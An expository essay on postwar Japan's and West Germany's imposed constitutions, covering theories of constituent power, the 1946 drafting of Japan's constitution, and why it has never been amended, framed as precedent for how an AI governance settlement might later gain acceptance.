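# Imposed constitutions in postwar Japan and Germany as precedents for legitimate imposition

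## What it means to impose a constitution, and for one to be accepted later

A constitution is imposed when someone other than the people it governs makes it or decides its main content. The best-known examples date from the years after the Second World War, when the Allies occupied Japan and Germany. American officials wrote most of the constitution that took effect in Japan in 1947. In western Germany, the Allies left the writing to Germans but set limits on what they could write. The resulting Basic Law of 1949 is now the constitution of united Germany. Both constitutions are still in force and came to have broad public support.

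The Japanese case is harder to explain. *Lessons on the Japanese Constitution*, from SPICE, a Stanford program that writes material for schools, gives the traditional account. In one week in February 1946, a committee of 24 Americans, military and civilian, drafted the text. General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the occupation, approved it, and his headquarters presented it to Japan's foreign minister as a settled matter. Later research credits the Japanese with a larger role. Yet the constitution reached its seventieth anniversary in May 2017 without a single formal amendment (Negishi, *Conference Report–Imposed Constitutions*, 2017). No other constitution in the world had gone so long without one, according to Law's *The Myth of the Imposed Constitution* (2013).

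*Baghdad, Tokyo, Kabul* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton 2008) counts forty-two occupation constitutions since 1816, defined as those adopted during a foreign occupation or soon after it, whoever wrote them. A few led to stable democracies, but more often they ended badly. The paper gives reasons to expect this. A government that breaks its constitution will usually get away with it unless many citizens resist at once, and nobody wants to resist alone. A written text helps because everyone can see the same limits and notice when the government crosses them. But people have to know and respect the text, and occupiers tend to draft in private, with a few local elites, for a public that may resent anything foreign. While the foreign army stays, citizens also have little reason to enforce the constitution themselves.

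Elkins and colleagues use Cuba as an example. After the Spanish-American War, the United States claimed a right to intervene if Cuban democracy failed, and Cuba's 1902 constitution included that right. Cuban factions then refused to compromise, and each tried to get the Americans to intervene on its side.

Politicians like to cite Japan and Germany because they turned out so differently. President George W. Bush used postwar Germany to justify an interim constitution for Iraq. Anyone defending an AI settlement, which is a lasting set of rules on who may build, own and direct advanced AI and how people share its benefits and powers, could use the same precedent. A few governments and companies could write such rules before most of the people bound by them had any say. Japan and West Germany would then be obvious examples, since people there also agreed to the rules after they were made, to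 the extent that they did.

### Constituent power

The main objection to imposing a constitution rests on the idea of constituent power, the authority of a people to give itself a constitution. This differs from the ordinary powers of government, such as a parliament's power to pass laws, which a constitution grants. Since the American and French revolutions, the standard view has been that a parliament's authority ultimately comes from the people. Preuss (2006), in *Perspectives on Post-Conflict Constitutionalism*, describes the binding force of constitutions today as resting on constituent power.

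Preuss, a German constitutional lawyer, argues that even a well-written constitution helps a people deliberate and learn from their mistakes only if they impose it on themselves. Constitutions limit what majorities can do. Courts strike down laws that a majority wants, and some rights cannot be changed by an ordinary vote. These limits need not make a people less free, because by accepting them the people become better able to deliberate and correct their mistakes. Someone who gives a friend her car keys before a party limits herself in a similar way. If the friend simply takes the keys, the effect on road safety is the same, but she has not bound herself to anything.

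An older tradition on the other side holds that if freedom belongs to everyone, it makes no difference who delivers it. In December 1792 the French revolutionary Convention announced to "liberated peoples" that France had chased away their tyrants and would protect their liberty. Napoleon's armies then carried that message across Europe, and it became hard to tell liberation from conquest. Preuss addresses this problem by separating two acts that tend to happen together. Removing a ruler whom people already see as an obstacle is liberation, whoever does it. But people can welcome that and still object to outsiders writing their constitution.

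A well-known problem with the idea of constituent power, however, is that someone has to decide who belongs to a people and where its borders run before that people can act. The people cannot decide this itself, because it does not yet exist as a body that can make decisions. *Avoidance of Constitutional Imposition and Democratic Constituent Power in Divided, Conflict-Ridden Societies* (Stratilatis 2018) discusses several theorists who build on this problem. Zoran Oklopcic points out that outside powers decided much of this in Bosnia and Kosovo. Hans Agné goes further, arguing that the founding of a state also concerns people outside it, so foreign involvement can be legitimate when the existing state restricts people's autonomy and the intervention aims to give as many people as possible more of it.

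Stratilatis keeps constituent power as a standard that permits outside involvement but requires restraint in its form, aims and extent. This seems about right. The gap in the theory shows that no founding is purely internal, but a people may still lose something when foreigners write the text.

### Surrender and occupation

In a military occupation, a foreign army governs a territory without annexing it. The occupier is normally supposed to act as a caretaker, and writing a new constitution goes well beyond that role. The Hague Regulations of 1907 required occupiers to respect the laws already in force unless absolutely prevented from doing so.

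The Allies' claim to do more rested on how the war ended. In an unconditional surrender, the losing side lays down its arms without negotiating terms, so no bargain limits what the victor may do next. Germany's military leadership surrendered unconditionally on May 8, 1945. As Preuss explains, most lawyers thought Germany continued to exist as a state but could no longer govern itself, because the Allies held supreme authority over it. The new United Nations Charter recognized the self-determination of peoples but made exceptions at the expense of the defeated enemy states, though it is not fully clear whether those exceptions covered self-determination. Japan announced on August 15, 1945 that it accepted the Potsdam Declaration, the Allies' published demand for surrender, and the occupation that followed lasted about seven years, according to testimony in the Senate Judiciary Committee's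 *Constitutionalism, Human Rights, and the Rule of Law in Iraq* (2003).

The Allies could give almost any order they liked, but in Preuss's view they could not produce an act of constituent power by ordering one. If they had ordered Germans to elect an assembly and adopt a constitution, Germans would have been obeying a command rather than exercising that power.

### Imposition as a scale

Frederick Schauer, whom Elkins and colleagues cite, classifies constitutions by origin as imposed, transplanted, indigenous or transnational. Transplanted constitutions borrow from abroad, indigenous ones are home-grown, and transnational ones draw on norms that circulate among many countries.

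Transnational influence makes it hard to draw a sharp line between imposed and freely adopted constitutions, because some of it is ordinary learning and some is closer to coercion. *Transnational Constitutions*, a statistical study of constitutional rights in 180 countries between 1948 and 2001, found that countries tend to follow the choices of their former colonizer and of countries with the same religion or aid donor. The influence was strongest when a nation adopted its first constitution.

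It is more useful to treat imposition as a matter of degree, as Contiades and Fotiadou do in *The Law and Legitimacy of Imposed Constitutions* (2018). At one end of their continuum a society makes its own laws and knows that it does. At the other end is heteronomy, which means rule by another. Three steps are enough to place the cases that matter here:

- Outsiders dictate the text. Foreign mediators drafted Bosnia's constitution of 1995, in English, as an annex to a peace agreement.
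- Local people write the text within limits that outsiders dictate. West Germany's Basic Law of 1949 is the standard example.
- Local people write the text under foreign pressure or with foreign advisers. Iraqis wrote their constitution of 2005 while American officials typed up the draft and translated the changes.

Japan belongs on the top step or a little below it, depending on how much weight one gives to the Japanese contribution. The bottom step includes cases as different as Iraq, which had a foreign army on its soil, and Timor-Leste, where the constituent assembly's secretariat merely included five foreign experts, four of them from Portugal, the former colonial power. A scale also helps explain some disagreements that look like disputes about fact. *Two concepts of constitutional legitimacy* (Harel and Shinar, 2022) classes the Basic Law among imposed constitutions, while Preuss thinks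 "imposition" is the wrong word for it. Both give much the same account of the Allies' conditions and veto, but they differ over how far up the scale a constitution must be to count as imposed.

Outside involvement in constitution-making has become less direct since 1945. Noah Feldman, a law professor who advised on Iraq's interim constitution, distinguishes "old-fashioned" imposition from a newer kind that takes place amid a general commitment to democratic self-determination, as Tecimer explains in *Scholarship in "Plain English"*. Saunders (2023), in *Constitution-Making as a Technique of International Law*, reports that constitution-making under military occupation or direct international administration has declined since the 2010s. International advice has not declined, and the United Nations issued new guidelines for it in 2020.

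An imposed constitution is conventionally understood as one that a victor forces on a people after war or conquest, which makes "imposed with consent" a contradiction. *Constitutions Imposed with Consent?* (Albert 2017) widens the term to cover any constitution that an external actor creates, governs or adapts, directly or indirectly. Some countries chose such arrangements. In the early 1930s, Canadian politicians invited the British Parliament to keep the power to amend Canada's constitution, which it did until 1982. Albert's other examples are Grenada, where outsiders adjudicate the constitution, and South Africa, where they have a part in interpreting it. An external actor can therefore hold power over a constitution with or without the people's agreement. Japan and Germany did not invite outside involvement, so any agreement they gave took another form.

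Law doubts that the word "imposed" is worth keeping, because every constitution has losers who would have preferred another text and is made through a mix of negotiation and coercion. He also asks on whom the Japanese constitution was imposed, since he finds that Japan's leaders resisted major change while the public favored it. Yaniv Roznai makes the related point that even when a constitution has no foreign author, founding generations, majorities, elites and judges impose it on everyone else.

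These are good reasons to ask on whom each constitution was imposed, but weaker reasons to drop the word "imposed". Losing a vote in one's own assembly is different from receiving a draft from a foreign army. Treating imposition as a matter of degree preserves that difference without implying that any constitution is entirely free of it.

Contiades and Fotiadou add a test separate from drafting, arguing that how far a constitution is imposed on a people depends on whether they can alter it. A people that receives a foreign text with a workable way to amend it can later repair much of the damage. But the absence of amendments does not always mean endorsement, since the amendment rules may be too strict or rival groups may block each other.

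### Endurance, acceptance and legitimacy

People who say that an imposed constitution "worked" may mean that it endured, that it was accepted, or that it was legitimate. Endurance is the number of years it stays in force. Acceptance means that people treat it as binding and support it, as shown by polls, votes and conduct. Legitimacy is its moral right to rule. Harel and Shinar distinguish acceptance from legitimacy by asking separately what makes people willing to obey a constitution and whether they have good reason to.

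In a hypothetical case, an outside power writes a constitution for an island with two rival towns, then leaves. Under this constitution, the fishing families, who belong to neither town, cannot vote, and each town can veto amendments. Both towns say in every poll that they dislike it, but each would rather keep it than let the other rewrite it, so it stays in force for sixty years without ever being accepted.

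In another version of the story, the townspeople love the text and vote for it by nine to one. It still excludes the fishing families, and after three years a neighboring state invades and abolishes it. This constitution was accepted, but it did not last, and it had no good claim to rule the people it excluded.

Now suppose the text treats everyone fairly and an elected assembly approves it, but a false rumor spreads that one clause hands the harbor to foreigners, and the islanders throw out the constitution within a year. The constitution may seem to have been legitimate but unlucky. Someone who thinks legitimacy needs continuing consent will say instead that the right to rule disappeared when the islanders turned against it.

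That disagreement runs through the whole literature on imposed constitutions. Harel and Shinar distinguish constitutions that people consider legitimate because they express the nation's will or character, as Americans tend to see theirs, from those considered legitimate because their content is just. They put Germany's, Japan's and Bosnia's in the second group. If just content can be enough, foreign authorship doesn't rule out legitimacy. But Harel and Shinar say their theory is mainly about what people believe, and a widespread belief that a constitution is just is still a form of acceptance.

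A constitution can last for reasons other than people's belief in it. Feldman (2006) argues in *Imposed Constitutions and Established Religion* that a constitution succeeds only when local self-interest establishes it, because outside pressure is by definition temporary.

A constitution can also lose acceptance long after its founding. Spaniards wrote their 1978 constitution themselves, but they negotiated it while a military coup was a real possibility. During the recent crisis over Catalan secession, one critic argued that many Spaniards had accepted the document only because they feared the alternatives, and that four decades later it had no strong claim to authority. Contiades and Fotiadou find this puzzling, since Spain amended the text in thirty-two days during the financial crisis, when the main parties agreed.

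## How Japan's constitution was written, 1945 to 1947

In August 1945 the Japanese government accepted the Potsdam Declaration on the understanding that the emperor would keep his powers as sovereign ruler. The Allies would not promise this, and replied that the emperor would be subject to the Allied commander and that the "freely expressed will of the Japanese people" would decide the form of government. The emperor nonetheless told his subjects that Japan had kept its *kokutai*, or national polity, meaning a nation united under an unbroken imperial line. *Topic 1 Popular Sovereignty and the Emperor System*, part of a documentary history by Japan's National Diet Library, traces much of the later trouble to the question of who was sovereign.

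The constitution then in force dated from 1889, during the Meiji emperor's reign, and made the emperor sovereign. Voters elected one house of the Diet, Japan's parliament. Members of the imperial family, nobles and imperial appointees filled the other, the House of Peers. Cabinet ministers answered to the emperor, not the Diet. According to Elkins and colleagues, the Japanese government thought it could satisfy the Allies by enforcing this constitution better.

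General MacArthur was Supreme Commander for the Allied Powers (SCAP), an abbreviation also used for his headquarters. In October 1945 he told the new prime minister, Kijuro Shidehara, to reform the whole constitution, but at first he left the drafting to the Japanese.

### The Matsumoto draft

Shidehara's cabinet gave the work to a committee under Joji Matsumoto, a professor of commercial law with close ties to the big industrial conglomerates. The committee changed little. The *Gist of the Revision of the Constitution* (National Diet Library), the summary that Matsumoto later sent to SCAP, kept the emperor sovereign and changed the Meiji text's description of him from "sacred and inviolable" to "supreme and inviolable".

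Other Japanese wanted much greater changes. The Communists proposed a people's republic, and the Socialists wanted to split power between the emperor and the Diet. A private group called the Constitution Investigation Association wrote a draft that made the people sovereign and limited the emperor to ceremonial duties, which is roughly his position today. So Japanese groups had drafted liberal constitutions before the Americans started on theirs.

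On February 1, 1946, the newspaper *Mainichi Shimbun* published a leaked version of the committee's work and criticized it as too conservative. The public disliked it too. General Courtney Whitney, who ran SCAP's Government Section, saw an opportunity to act before the Far Eastern Commission was due to start work on February 26. The Allied foreign ministers had agreed in December to create the commission, a body of Allied governments that would have authority over constitutional change in Japan. According to the National Diet Library's *Formulation of the GHQ Draft and Response of the Japanese Government*, Whitney told MacArthur that he was free to reform the constitution himself until the commission set a policy.

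### One week in February

On February 3 MacArthur gave Whitney a short note of instructions. The emperor would stay at the head of state, but he would act under the constitution and answer to the people's will. Japan would renounce war, and the nobility would lose its privileges. In January Washington had sent MacArthur a policy paper that left the Japanese to choose between abolishing the throne and making it more democratic. By then he had more or less decided to keep the emperor, because he thought this would make the occupation run more smoothly.

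The next day Whitney told his staff that they were now a constitutional convention. *The Wilson Quarterly*'s *Six Days to Reinvent Japan* later collected the drafters' memories. The group included a doctor, a novelist, five lawyers and a former governor of Puerto Rico, and most of them had supported Roosevelt's New Deal. Colonel Charles Kades, who chaired the steering committee, said that his knowledge of Japan had been "zero". Beate Sirota, who was 22 and had grown up in Japan, took a jeep around Tokyo's libraries to borrow foreign constitutions, taking only a few from each so that the librarians would not become suspicious.

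*Durable Democracy* (Dower, Robinson and Seraphim, 2003) reports that two drafters on the steering committee thought the Japanese were not ready for democracy. Most of the drafters seem to have believed that liberal principles would work anywhere.

Sirota wrote the provisions on women's rights. The US Constitution had no equal-rights clause to copy, and the Japanese parties' drafts offered nothing useful. Her committee's first version is in *Original drafts of committee reports*, from GHQ (general headquarters, another name for SCAP's offices). It based marriage on "mutual consent instead of parental coercion" and "cooperation instead of male domination". It also required the Diet to pass laws to help expectant and nursing mothers and secure the rights of illegitimate and adopted children.

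Sirota wanted these details because she expected male officials to evade anything vague. Kades thought they belonged in ordinary laws. She argued with him in a hallway and began to cry, but the steering committee still cut the details. The general principle survived as Article 24, which requires laws on marriage, property and divorce to respect "the essential equality of the sexes". Article 24 is one of the most clearly American parts of the constitution. It also shows why it matters on whom a provision is imposed, since it took power from husbands and fathers and gave rights to women.

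### Who thought of Article 9

Article 9 renounces war and bars Japan from maintaining armed forces. MacArthur's note had also ruled out war even for Japan's own security. Kades struck that part out because he thought it impractical to forbid a country to defend itself.

MacArthur later wrote that the idea of renouncing war came from Shidehara, and Shidehara said the same. The Kyoto Journal's *Japan's Peacemaker*, an interview with a scholar who accepts this account, dates the proposal to a visit on January 24, 1946. But *Who Is the Author of Article 9 of the Constitution of Japan?* describes a conversation in which MacArthur urged Shidehara to take moral leadership by renouncing war, and Shidehara answered that other countries might not follow, which is an odd reply if the idea was his.

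Both men also had a motive to credit Shidehara with the peace clause. Such a clause looks better if the defeated country proposed it, and Shidehara may have preferred to be remembered as its author rather than as someone who gave in to it.

Washington is unlikely to have proposed abolishing Japan's military, since in its January paper it assumed that Japan would have one and asked only for civilian control of it. According to the National Diet Library's *Topic 2 Renunciation of War*, some Japanese officials on Matsumoto's committee already wanted to remove every military provision and make Japan the "world's first nonmilitary peaceful country", but they lost the argument to colleagues who wanted to allow for a minimal defense force. The idea could have come from either side, but only MacArthur was in a position to insist on it.

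### The meeting of February 13

While SCAP was secretly writing its own draft, it asked Matsumoto for his, which he submitted on February 8. He and the foreign minister, Shigeru Yoshida, expected to discuss Matsumoto's draft when Whitney arrived at Yoshida's official residence on the morning of February 13, and they had their notes spread out on the table. Three American officers signed an account of the meeting, the National Diet Library's *Record of Events on 13 February 1946* (1946).

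Whitney sat with his back to the sun, so that the light fell on the faces of the Japanese. He told them that their draft was "wholly unacceptable" and gave them copies of the American one. He went out to the garden while they read it, and an American plane flew over. When Yoshida's assistant came outside, Whitney told him, six months after the United States had bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, that the Americans were "enjoying the warmth of atomic energy".

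Whitney then told the ministers that other countries wanted to investigate the emperor as a war criminal. MacArthur had resisted them but was "not omnipotent", Whitney said, and accepting the new constitution would make the emperor "practically unassailable". He said MacArthur did not require the cabinet to adopt the text, but MacArthur would put its principles before the people himself if the cabinet refused. Whitney also told the ministers that accepting the draft was their "only hope of survival".

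By the officers' account, Whitney made no explicit threat to hand over the emperor. He said that other governments might get to the emperor, and that this constitution was the best protection. But MacArthur was the one providing that protection, so the ministers can't have been very reassured. The threat to the cabinet was plainer. If MacArthur went over its head, he would be appealing to a public that had just rejected the Matsumoto draft. Matsumoto kept his own notes of the meeting, and the National Diet Library's *Records of the Meeting when GHQ Draft was Presented to Japanese Government* (2003) finds no major differences between the two accounts.

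Whitney left some room for bargaining. The American draft had a one-house parliament, and Matsumoto objected that policy would swing from one extreme to the other whenever the majority changed. Whitney saw no need for a House of Peers once there were no peers, but he promised to consider a second house and any other change that did not alter the basic principles.

### Resistance through translation

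Matsumoto sent SCAP a further defense of his draft a few days later, without success. On February 22, four days before the Far Eastern Commission was due to begin, the cabinet decided to accept the American proposal. Matsumoto and Tatsuo Sato, an official from the Bureau of Legislation, then wrote a Japanese version in secret.

The Japanese drafters were supposed to base their version on the American text, but they changed it. Matsumoto left out the preamble, which declared the people sovereign. He also removed the Diet's part in passing the Imperial Household Law, which governs the throne. His version gave rights only to *kokumin*, or Japanese nationals, whereas the American committee had written an article protecting foreigners. The Americans had based the emperor's position on the people's "sovereign will", but the Japanese draft changed this to "supreme will", which made it less clear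 who was sovereign.

SCAP kept asking the Japanese government to hurry. The government delivered its draft on March 4 in Japanese because it had run out of time to translate it, according to the National Diet Library's *Drafting the Constitution of Japan (March 2 Draft)*. SCAP's staff noticed the differences from their own draft as they translated it into English.

According to the National Diet Library's *Negotiations with GHQ and Drafting the Constitution of Japan*, Kades and Matsumoto argued fiercely, and early in the afternoon Matsumoto left, saying he had to attend a meeting about the economy. Sato stayed. From about 8:30 that evening, he and his staff went through the text article by article with the Americans, all night and into the next day. The cabinet reviewed each part as it arrived. By five in the afternoon on March 5 it had agreed to comply and was on its way to the palace.

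The Japanese won two important changes in these weeks: the addition of a second house, although voters would elect it, and the removal of the article later known as the "red article", which gave the state ultimate title to all land and natural resources. Elkins and colleagues point out that both made the constitution more like the American one. The drafters had been less interested in copying their own system than in building institutions they thought would work.

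The preamble was restored, along with most of the American wording on the emperor. Matsumoto also tried to delete a reference to the "age-old struggle of man to be free", but Whitney insisted on keeping it.

### Why both sides hid the author

On March 6 the cabinet published an outline of the constitution as its own work, and MacArthur announced his support. Yoshida had asked for secrecy at the February meeting, and Whitney had answered that it was for the ministers' protection, not MacArthur's, but it served both. The ministers wanted to avoid the embarrassment of presenting a foreign text to their own parliament. MacArthur needed the public to see the constitution as Japanese, and he needed the other Allies, some of whom wanted the emperor punished, to believe that he did not control the matter.

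The Far Eastern Commission could see that SCAP was deeply involved in the drafting. It asked MacArthur to postpone the April 10 general election, because voters would have little time to study the draft, and to send a staff member to discuss it. He refused both requests. Even the US government had not expected the announcement. The State Department, caught between MacArthur and the commission, had to say that the commission would see the constitution before it became law.

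SCAP's censors suppressed any mention in the Japanese press of SCAP's role in writing the constitution, even though the draft itself promised that "no censorship shall be maintained". Newspapers could debate the clauses on the emperor and the renunciation of war, but not who had written them. Many people guessed, and one journalist said the text "smelled of butter", meaning that it was American. But because nobody could print this guess, it was hard to debate, and opponents of the draft could not openly use one of their best arguments. The public debate of 1946 is therefore decent evidence of what people thought of the constitution's contents, but it is a poor guide to whether they would have accepted who wrote it.

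### The election and the Diet

Women voted for the first time in the election of April 10. The Allies described it as a kind of referendum on the constitution, but few candidates discussed it, and voters had seen only the outline. The full draft, published on April 17, was in colloquial Japanese, whereas the Meiji constitution had been in an archaic legal language that few people could follow. Elkins and colleagues think the clearer wording later made it easier for citizens to enforce the constitution.

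In May, the Far Eastern Commission's *Criteria for the Adoption of a New Japanese Constitution* (1946) required enough time for debate, complete legal continuity with the constitution of 1889, and a method of adoption that showed the free will of the Japanese people. MacArthur announced the same three principles in June.

To preserve legal continuity, the new constitution had to pass as an amendment under Article 73 of the Meiji Constitution, which required the emperor to propose it and two-thirds of each house to approve it. The sovereign emperor therefore had to propose ending his own sovereignty, and the nobles in the House of Peers had to vote to replace their house with an elected one. This procedure fit poorly with the preamble, which presented the people as the authors. The legal scholar Tatsukichi Minobe pointed out in the Privy Council, which advised the emperor, that the people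 had had little influence on the draft. He was the only member to oppose the draft in the council's first vote.

The Diet debated the bill through the summer. Tokujiro Kanamori, the minister responsible for the constitution, kept claiming that it was a Japanese draft, though the question of who had written it became pressing several times. He also told members that the bill changed the form of government but not the national polity, which he described as the people's unity in their devotion to the emperor. Kades found this hard to follow and asked for an explanation, and then for a clear statement of popular sovereignty. The House of Representatives added one to both the preamble and Article 1.

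A subcommittee with members from several parties revised the bill in closed meetings in July and August. The National Diet Library's *Documents with Commentaries Part 4 Deliberations in the Imperial Diet* lists the main changes. Representatives added a right to a minimum standard of living and compensation for people wrongly imprisoned. They also required the prime minister and most of the cabinet to be members of the Diet, and transferred the imperial family's property to the nation.

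They also added a phrase to Article 9, later called the Ashida amendment after the subcommittee's chairman, Hitoshi Ashida. With this addition, the article said that Japan would give up armed forces "in order to accomplish the aim of the preceding paragraph". Since that paragraph renounced war as a means of settling international disputes, the commission concluded that Japan might now keep forces for self-defense. It asked for a rule that all ministers be civilians, and SCAP had the Japanese government add one in the House of Peers. The Japanese government did not think the phrase had changed anything.

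Some of the changes made in the Diet followed Allied demands, namely the clear statement of popular sovereignty, the guarantee of universal suffrage and the rule that ministers must be civilians. The Diet could add rights and adjust the provisions on the cabinet, but it could not return sovereignty to the emperor.

The National Diet Library's *Part 4 Deliberations in the Imperial Diet* records that the House of Representatives passed the bill by 421 to 8 on August 24, 1946. The House of Peers approved a revised version on October 6, and the House of Representatives accepted it the next day with five votes against. The emperor promulgated the constitution on November 3, and it took effect on May 3, 1947.

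### How American the text is

Elkins and colleagues tried to measure how much the constitution resembles others. They took 92 items, nearly all of them yes-or-no questions about whether a constitution contains a certain right, and scored each pair of constitutions with a standard measure called Pearson's phi:

φ = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

Here *a* is the number of rights in both texts, *d* is the number in neither, and *b* and *c* are the numbers found only in one text and only in the other. A score of 1 means complete agreement and −1 means complete disagreement.

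Of the 63 sampled constitutions that were in force in or before 1946, Japan's own 1889 constitution was the most similar to its new one. The U.S. Constitution ranked sixth.

This surprising result comes from comparing 92 items that cover only rights, so it leaves out the change in who was sovereign. The comparison also counts a right as present even if the text qualifies it. The Meiji Constitution allowed ordinary laws to limit many of its rights, and a promise of free speech within the limits of the law protects much less than one that binds the legislature. The comparison does show that the Americans did not simply export their own bill of rights, and that much of the list would have looked familiar to Japanese readers, but it gives little evidence about who chose the list.

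### Imposition, collusion or myth

Elkins and colleagues call the story "one of collusion more than imposition". This seems right for the months after March 1946, since SCAP and the cabinet worked together to get the text through the Diet and conceal its origin. But the cabinet joined in only after Whitney's visit. Elkins and colleagues think that a united Japanese elite could have rejected the draft, and that the Far Eastern Commission would then probably have imposed its own settlement, perhaps including hanging the emperor. If so, the ministers had a real choice but made it under duress.

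Law goes further and calls the imposed constitution a myth. Polls from the time suggest that the public wanted the changes its leaders resisted, so he describes what MacArthur did as agenda control, the power to decide which options are considered. Instead of the Matsumoto draft, which the cabinet would have offered, MacArthur got the Japanese something closer to what they wanted. Law adds in *Three Popular Misconceptions About the Japanese Constitution* that when MacArthur raised the idea of a referendum soon after adoption, Yoshida's government turned it down on the grounds that the public opposed any revision.

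This is a strong argument against the claim that the Americans forced the constitution on an unwilling nation. But Law concedes that the Japanese government was never free to reject its basic principles, and the power to set the agenda is considerable. People who prefer one draft to another may like a third even more, and the Japanese never got to compare the American draft with the Constitution Investigation Association's. The popularity of reform even suggests that MacArthur could have let the Diet elected in April write its own constitution. He hurried because of the commission, not because the public was unwilling. If he had waited, though, the commission might have dictated harsher terms, or the conservatives might have stalled.

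The word "imposed" describes the cabinet's experience in February better than the public's. Most people probably preferred the new constitution to the old one, but they could not refuse its principles, and SCAP and their own government misled them about who had written it.

The constitution did give the Japanese a way to change it later. An early American draft required three-quarters of the Diet to approve any amendment, and two-thirds of voters as well for some amendments. According to Dower and colleagues, Kades opposed restrictions on amendment. The final rule, which requires two-thirds of each house and a simple majority in a referendum, is easier to meet but still demanding.

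## Why Japan's constitution has survived unamended

The Diet has never put an amendment to the voters, even though the conservative Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) has called for revision since its founding in 1955 and has governed Japan for most of the time since.

One explanation is that the Japanese people came to value the constitution and would not let politicians amend it. Another is that left and right each had too much to lose from reopening it. A third is that governments never needed an amendment, because they could get most of what they wanted by interpreting the existing text loosely. The answer matters to anyone who cites Japan as a precedent, since only the first explanation depends on the public having accepted the constitution.

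### What the public thought

In May 1946, before the Diet took up the draft, the *Mainichi Shimbun* published a poll of 2,000 people. Eighty-five percent supported making the emperor a symbol, and 13 percent opposed it. Seventy percent thought the clause renouncing war was necessary, and 28 percent did not. Sixty-five percent supported the chapter on rights and duties, while 33 percent wanted to revise it.

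Scholars, including Law, often cite this poll to show that the Japanese endorsed the constitution from the start. In *Constitutional Stability in Japan Not Due to Popular Approval*, Yokodaido (2019) reports the political scientist Shiro Sakaiya's objection that the respondents were unrepresentative. University graduates made up 39 percent of them and public servants 24 percent. Only 13 percent were women and 6 percent farmers, at a time when about half of Japanese workers farmed. The poll is decent evidence that educated men liked the draft, but a poor guide to opinion in the countryside or among women, who had the most to gain from Article 24.

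Sakaiya collected more than 1,200 polls taken between 1945 and 2016 for his book *Constitution and Public Opinion* and concluded that the public had never thought the constitution perfect or untouchable. Yokodaido goes further and writes that a majority always favors amending it, which seems too strong. Asia Society's *The Spirit of the Japanese Constitution*, which draws on the same book, says support for revision has risen and fallen. It cites polls by the broadcaster NHK that found only 32 percent in favor in 2020 and 35 percent in 2022. Yet in 2023 the newspaper *Yomiuri Shimbun* found 61 percent in favor and 33 percent against.

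Results this far apart suggest that the wording of the question matters a lot. Since the 1950s, pollsters have usually asked whether the constitution needs revision without naming any provision. In a May 2023 essay, the constitutional scholar Asaho Mizushima compares this to asking whether the civil code needs revision, since the answer depends on which article the respondent has in mind. In the *Asahi Shimbun*'s poll that year, 52 percent said the constitution needed changing and 52 percent called it a good constitution, so some people must have said both.

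People can accept a constitution and still want to amend it, as many Americans do. Sakaiya's polls are good evidence that the Japanese do not revere their constitution, but they could still accept it.

Voters have also never blocked an amendment directly, because none has reached a referendum. They could only discourage politicians from trying, so it was in the Diet that revision stopped.

### A bargain that neither side wanted to reopen

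Article 96 requires two-thirds of all members of each house, not just of those present, to approve an amendment before it can go to a referendum. In today's 465-seat lower house, that means 310 votes. Sakaiya considers this rule the main reason the constitution has never been amended.

Yokodaido is less sure, because other countries have amended their constitutions under rules about as strict. One ranking of 32 countries by difficulty of amendment put the United States first and Japan tenth. A two-thirds rule stops an amendment only when its opponents hold more than a third of the seats, so the rule can't explain much unless we also know who held those seats and what they wanted.

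Elkins and colleagues argue that Japan's constitution became self-enforcing, which means that every group powerful enough to break it preferred to keep it. A party to an ordinary contract can go to court if the other party breaks it, but the parties to a constitution have no outside enforcer once an occupying army has left. The constitution lasts only if the groups that lost something in the original bargain, even if they dislike it, still expect to do worse by gambling on a new one.

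An example with made-up numbers shows how this works. Suppose Japan has only two political camps and only two clauses matter, one keeping the throne and the other, Article 9, renouncing war. The right gives 7 points to keeping the throne and 3 to removing Article 9. The left gives 7 points to keeping Article 9 and 3 to abolishing the throne. Since the constitution contains both clauses, each camp gets 7 of a possible 10 points and has to accept one clause it dislikes.

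If either camp reopens the bargain, the two fight over the whole text. The winner rewrites both clauses to its liking and gets 10 points, and the loser gets none. The fight itself costs each camp 1 point. If *p* is the right's chance of winning, then the right can expect this score from reopening the bargain:

10*p* − 1

With even odds, the right can expect 4 points from reopening the constitution, which is less than the 7 it already has. The left faces the same calculation, so both leave the constitution alone. The right would want to reopen it only if 10*p* − 1 were greater than 7, which requires a better than 80 percent chance of winning.

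In the Diet debates of 1946, the left wanted Article 9 to guard against a return to militarism, while the right was more worried about the emperor. During the Cold War, the Socialists regularly won enough seats to block any change to Article 9, but never enough to abolish the throne or remake the economy.

The conservatives were also divided. Ichiro Hatoyama and Nobusuke Kishi, who both became prime minister, wanted to revise the constitution. Shigeru Yoshida, who as foreign minister had received the American draft in 1946, led a more pragmatic group that was willing to accept the constitution as it was.

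Conservatives had an early chance to revise the constitution. Almost as soon as Japan adopted it, the Far Eastern Commission complained that the commission had never given its approval, which it thought the Allies' agreement required. The commission wanted Japan to review the constitution, but according to Elkins and colleagues, the Japanese government made promises and never revised it. One possible reason is that the Allies still occupied Japan and some of them wanted to punish the emperor, so conservatives could have lost the monarchy in a new round of bargaining.

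This danger ended with the occupation, but the conservatives still lacked the votes to amend the constitution. A government commission studied revision from 1956 to 1964 but could not reach a consensus.

The bargain faced its hardest test in 1960, when Kishi, by then prime minister, wanted a new security treaty with the United States that would give Japan a larger role in its own defense. Opposition members of the Diet saw the treaty as a threat to Article 9. Kishi pushed it through while they were absent, and thousands of people protested in the streets. He resigned, and Hayato Ikeda, one of the pragmatists, replaced him. For about thirty years afterward, the LDP no longer called loudly for an amendment.

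Elkins and colleagues interpret this as a case of citizens enforcing their constitution. The government overstepped, enough people saw it and acted together, and the prime minister lost his job. This reading is convincing for Kishi's methods but less so for Article 9, because the treaty stayed in force. Later prime ministers could conclude that shutting the opposition out of the Diet was dangerous, but that they could still stretch the peace clause if they were careful about procedure.

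The dispute over Article 9, the peace clause, also kept the rest of the constitution from being amended, because even uncontroversial changes to other articles became fights about Article 9. Yokodaido describes two camps, the *goken-ha*, who defend the constitution, and the *kaiken-ha*, who want to revise it. Defenders opposed even minor amendments because they feared that each would make the next one easier. Revisionists wanted minor amendments in order to get the public used to changing the constitution.

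Some of the defenders began as opponents. In 1946 Sanzo Nosaka, a Communist Party leader, strongly opposed Article 9 because he thought it would undermine Japan's independence. The party officially joined the defenders in 1994 and is now among the strongest. One would expect this if groups come to value a bargain that protects them from their rivals.

Events after the Cold War are the main difficulty for the self-enforcement account. The Socialists collapsed in the 1990s, and the new opposition party included former LDP hawks who had their own proposals for revision. In the example, the right's chance of winning had risen well above 80 percent. Writing in 2008, Elkins and colleagues concluded that the old equilibrium no longer held and that reform of the central bargain was likely within a few years, though they expected most of the text to stay the same.

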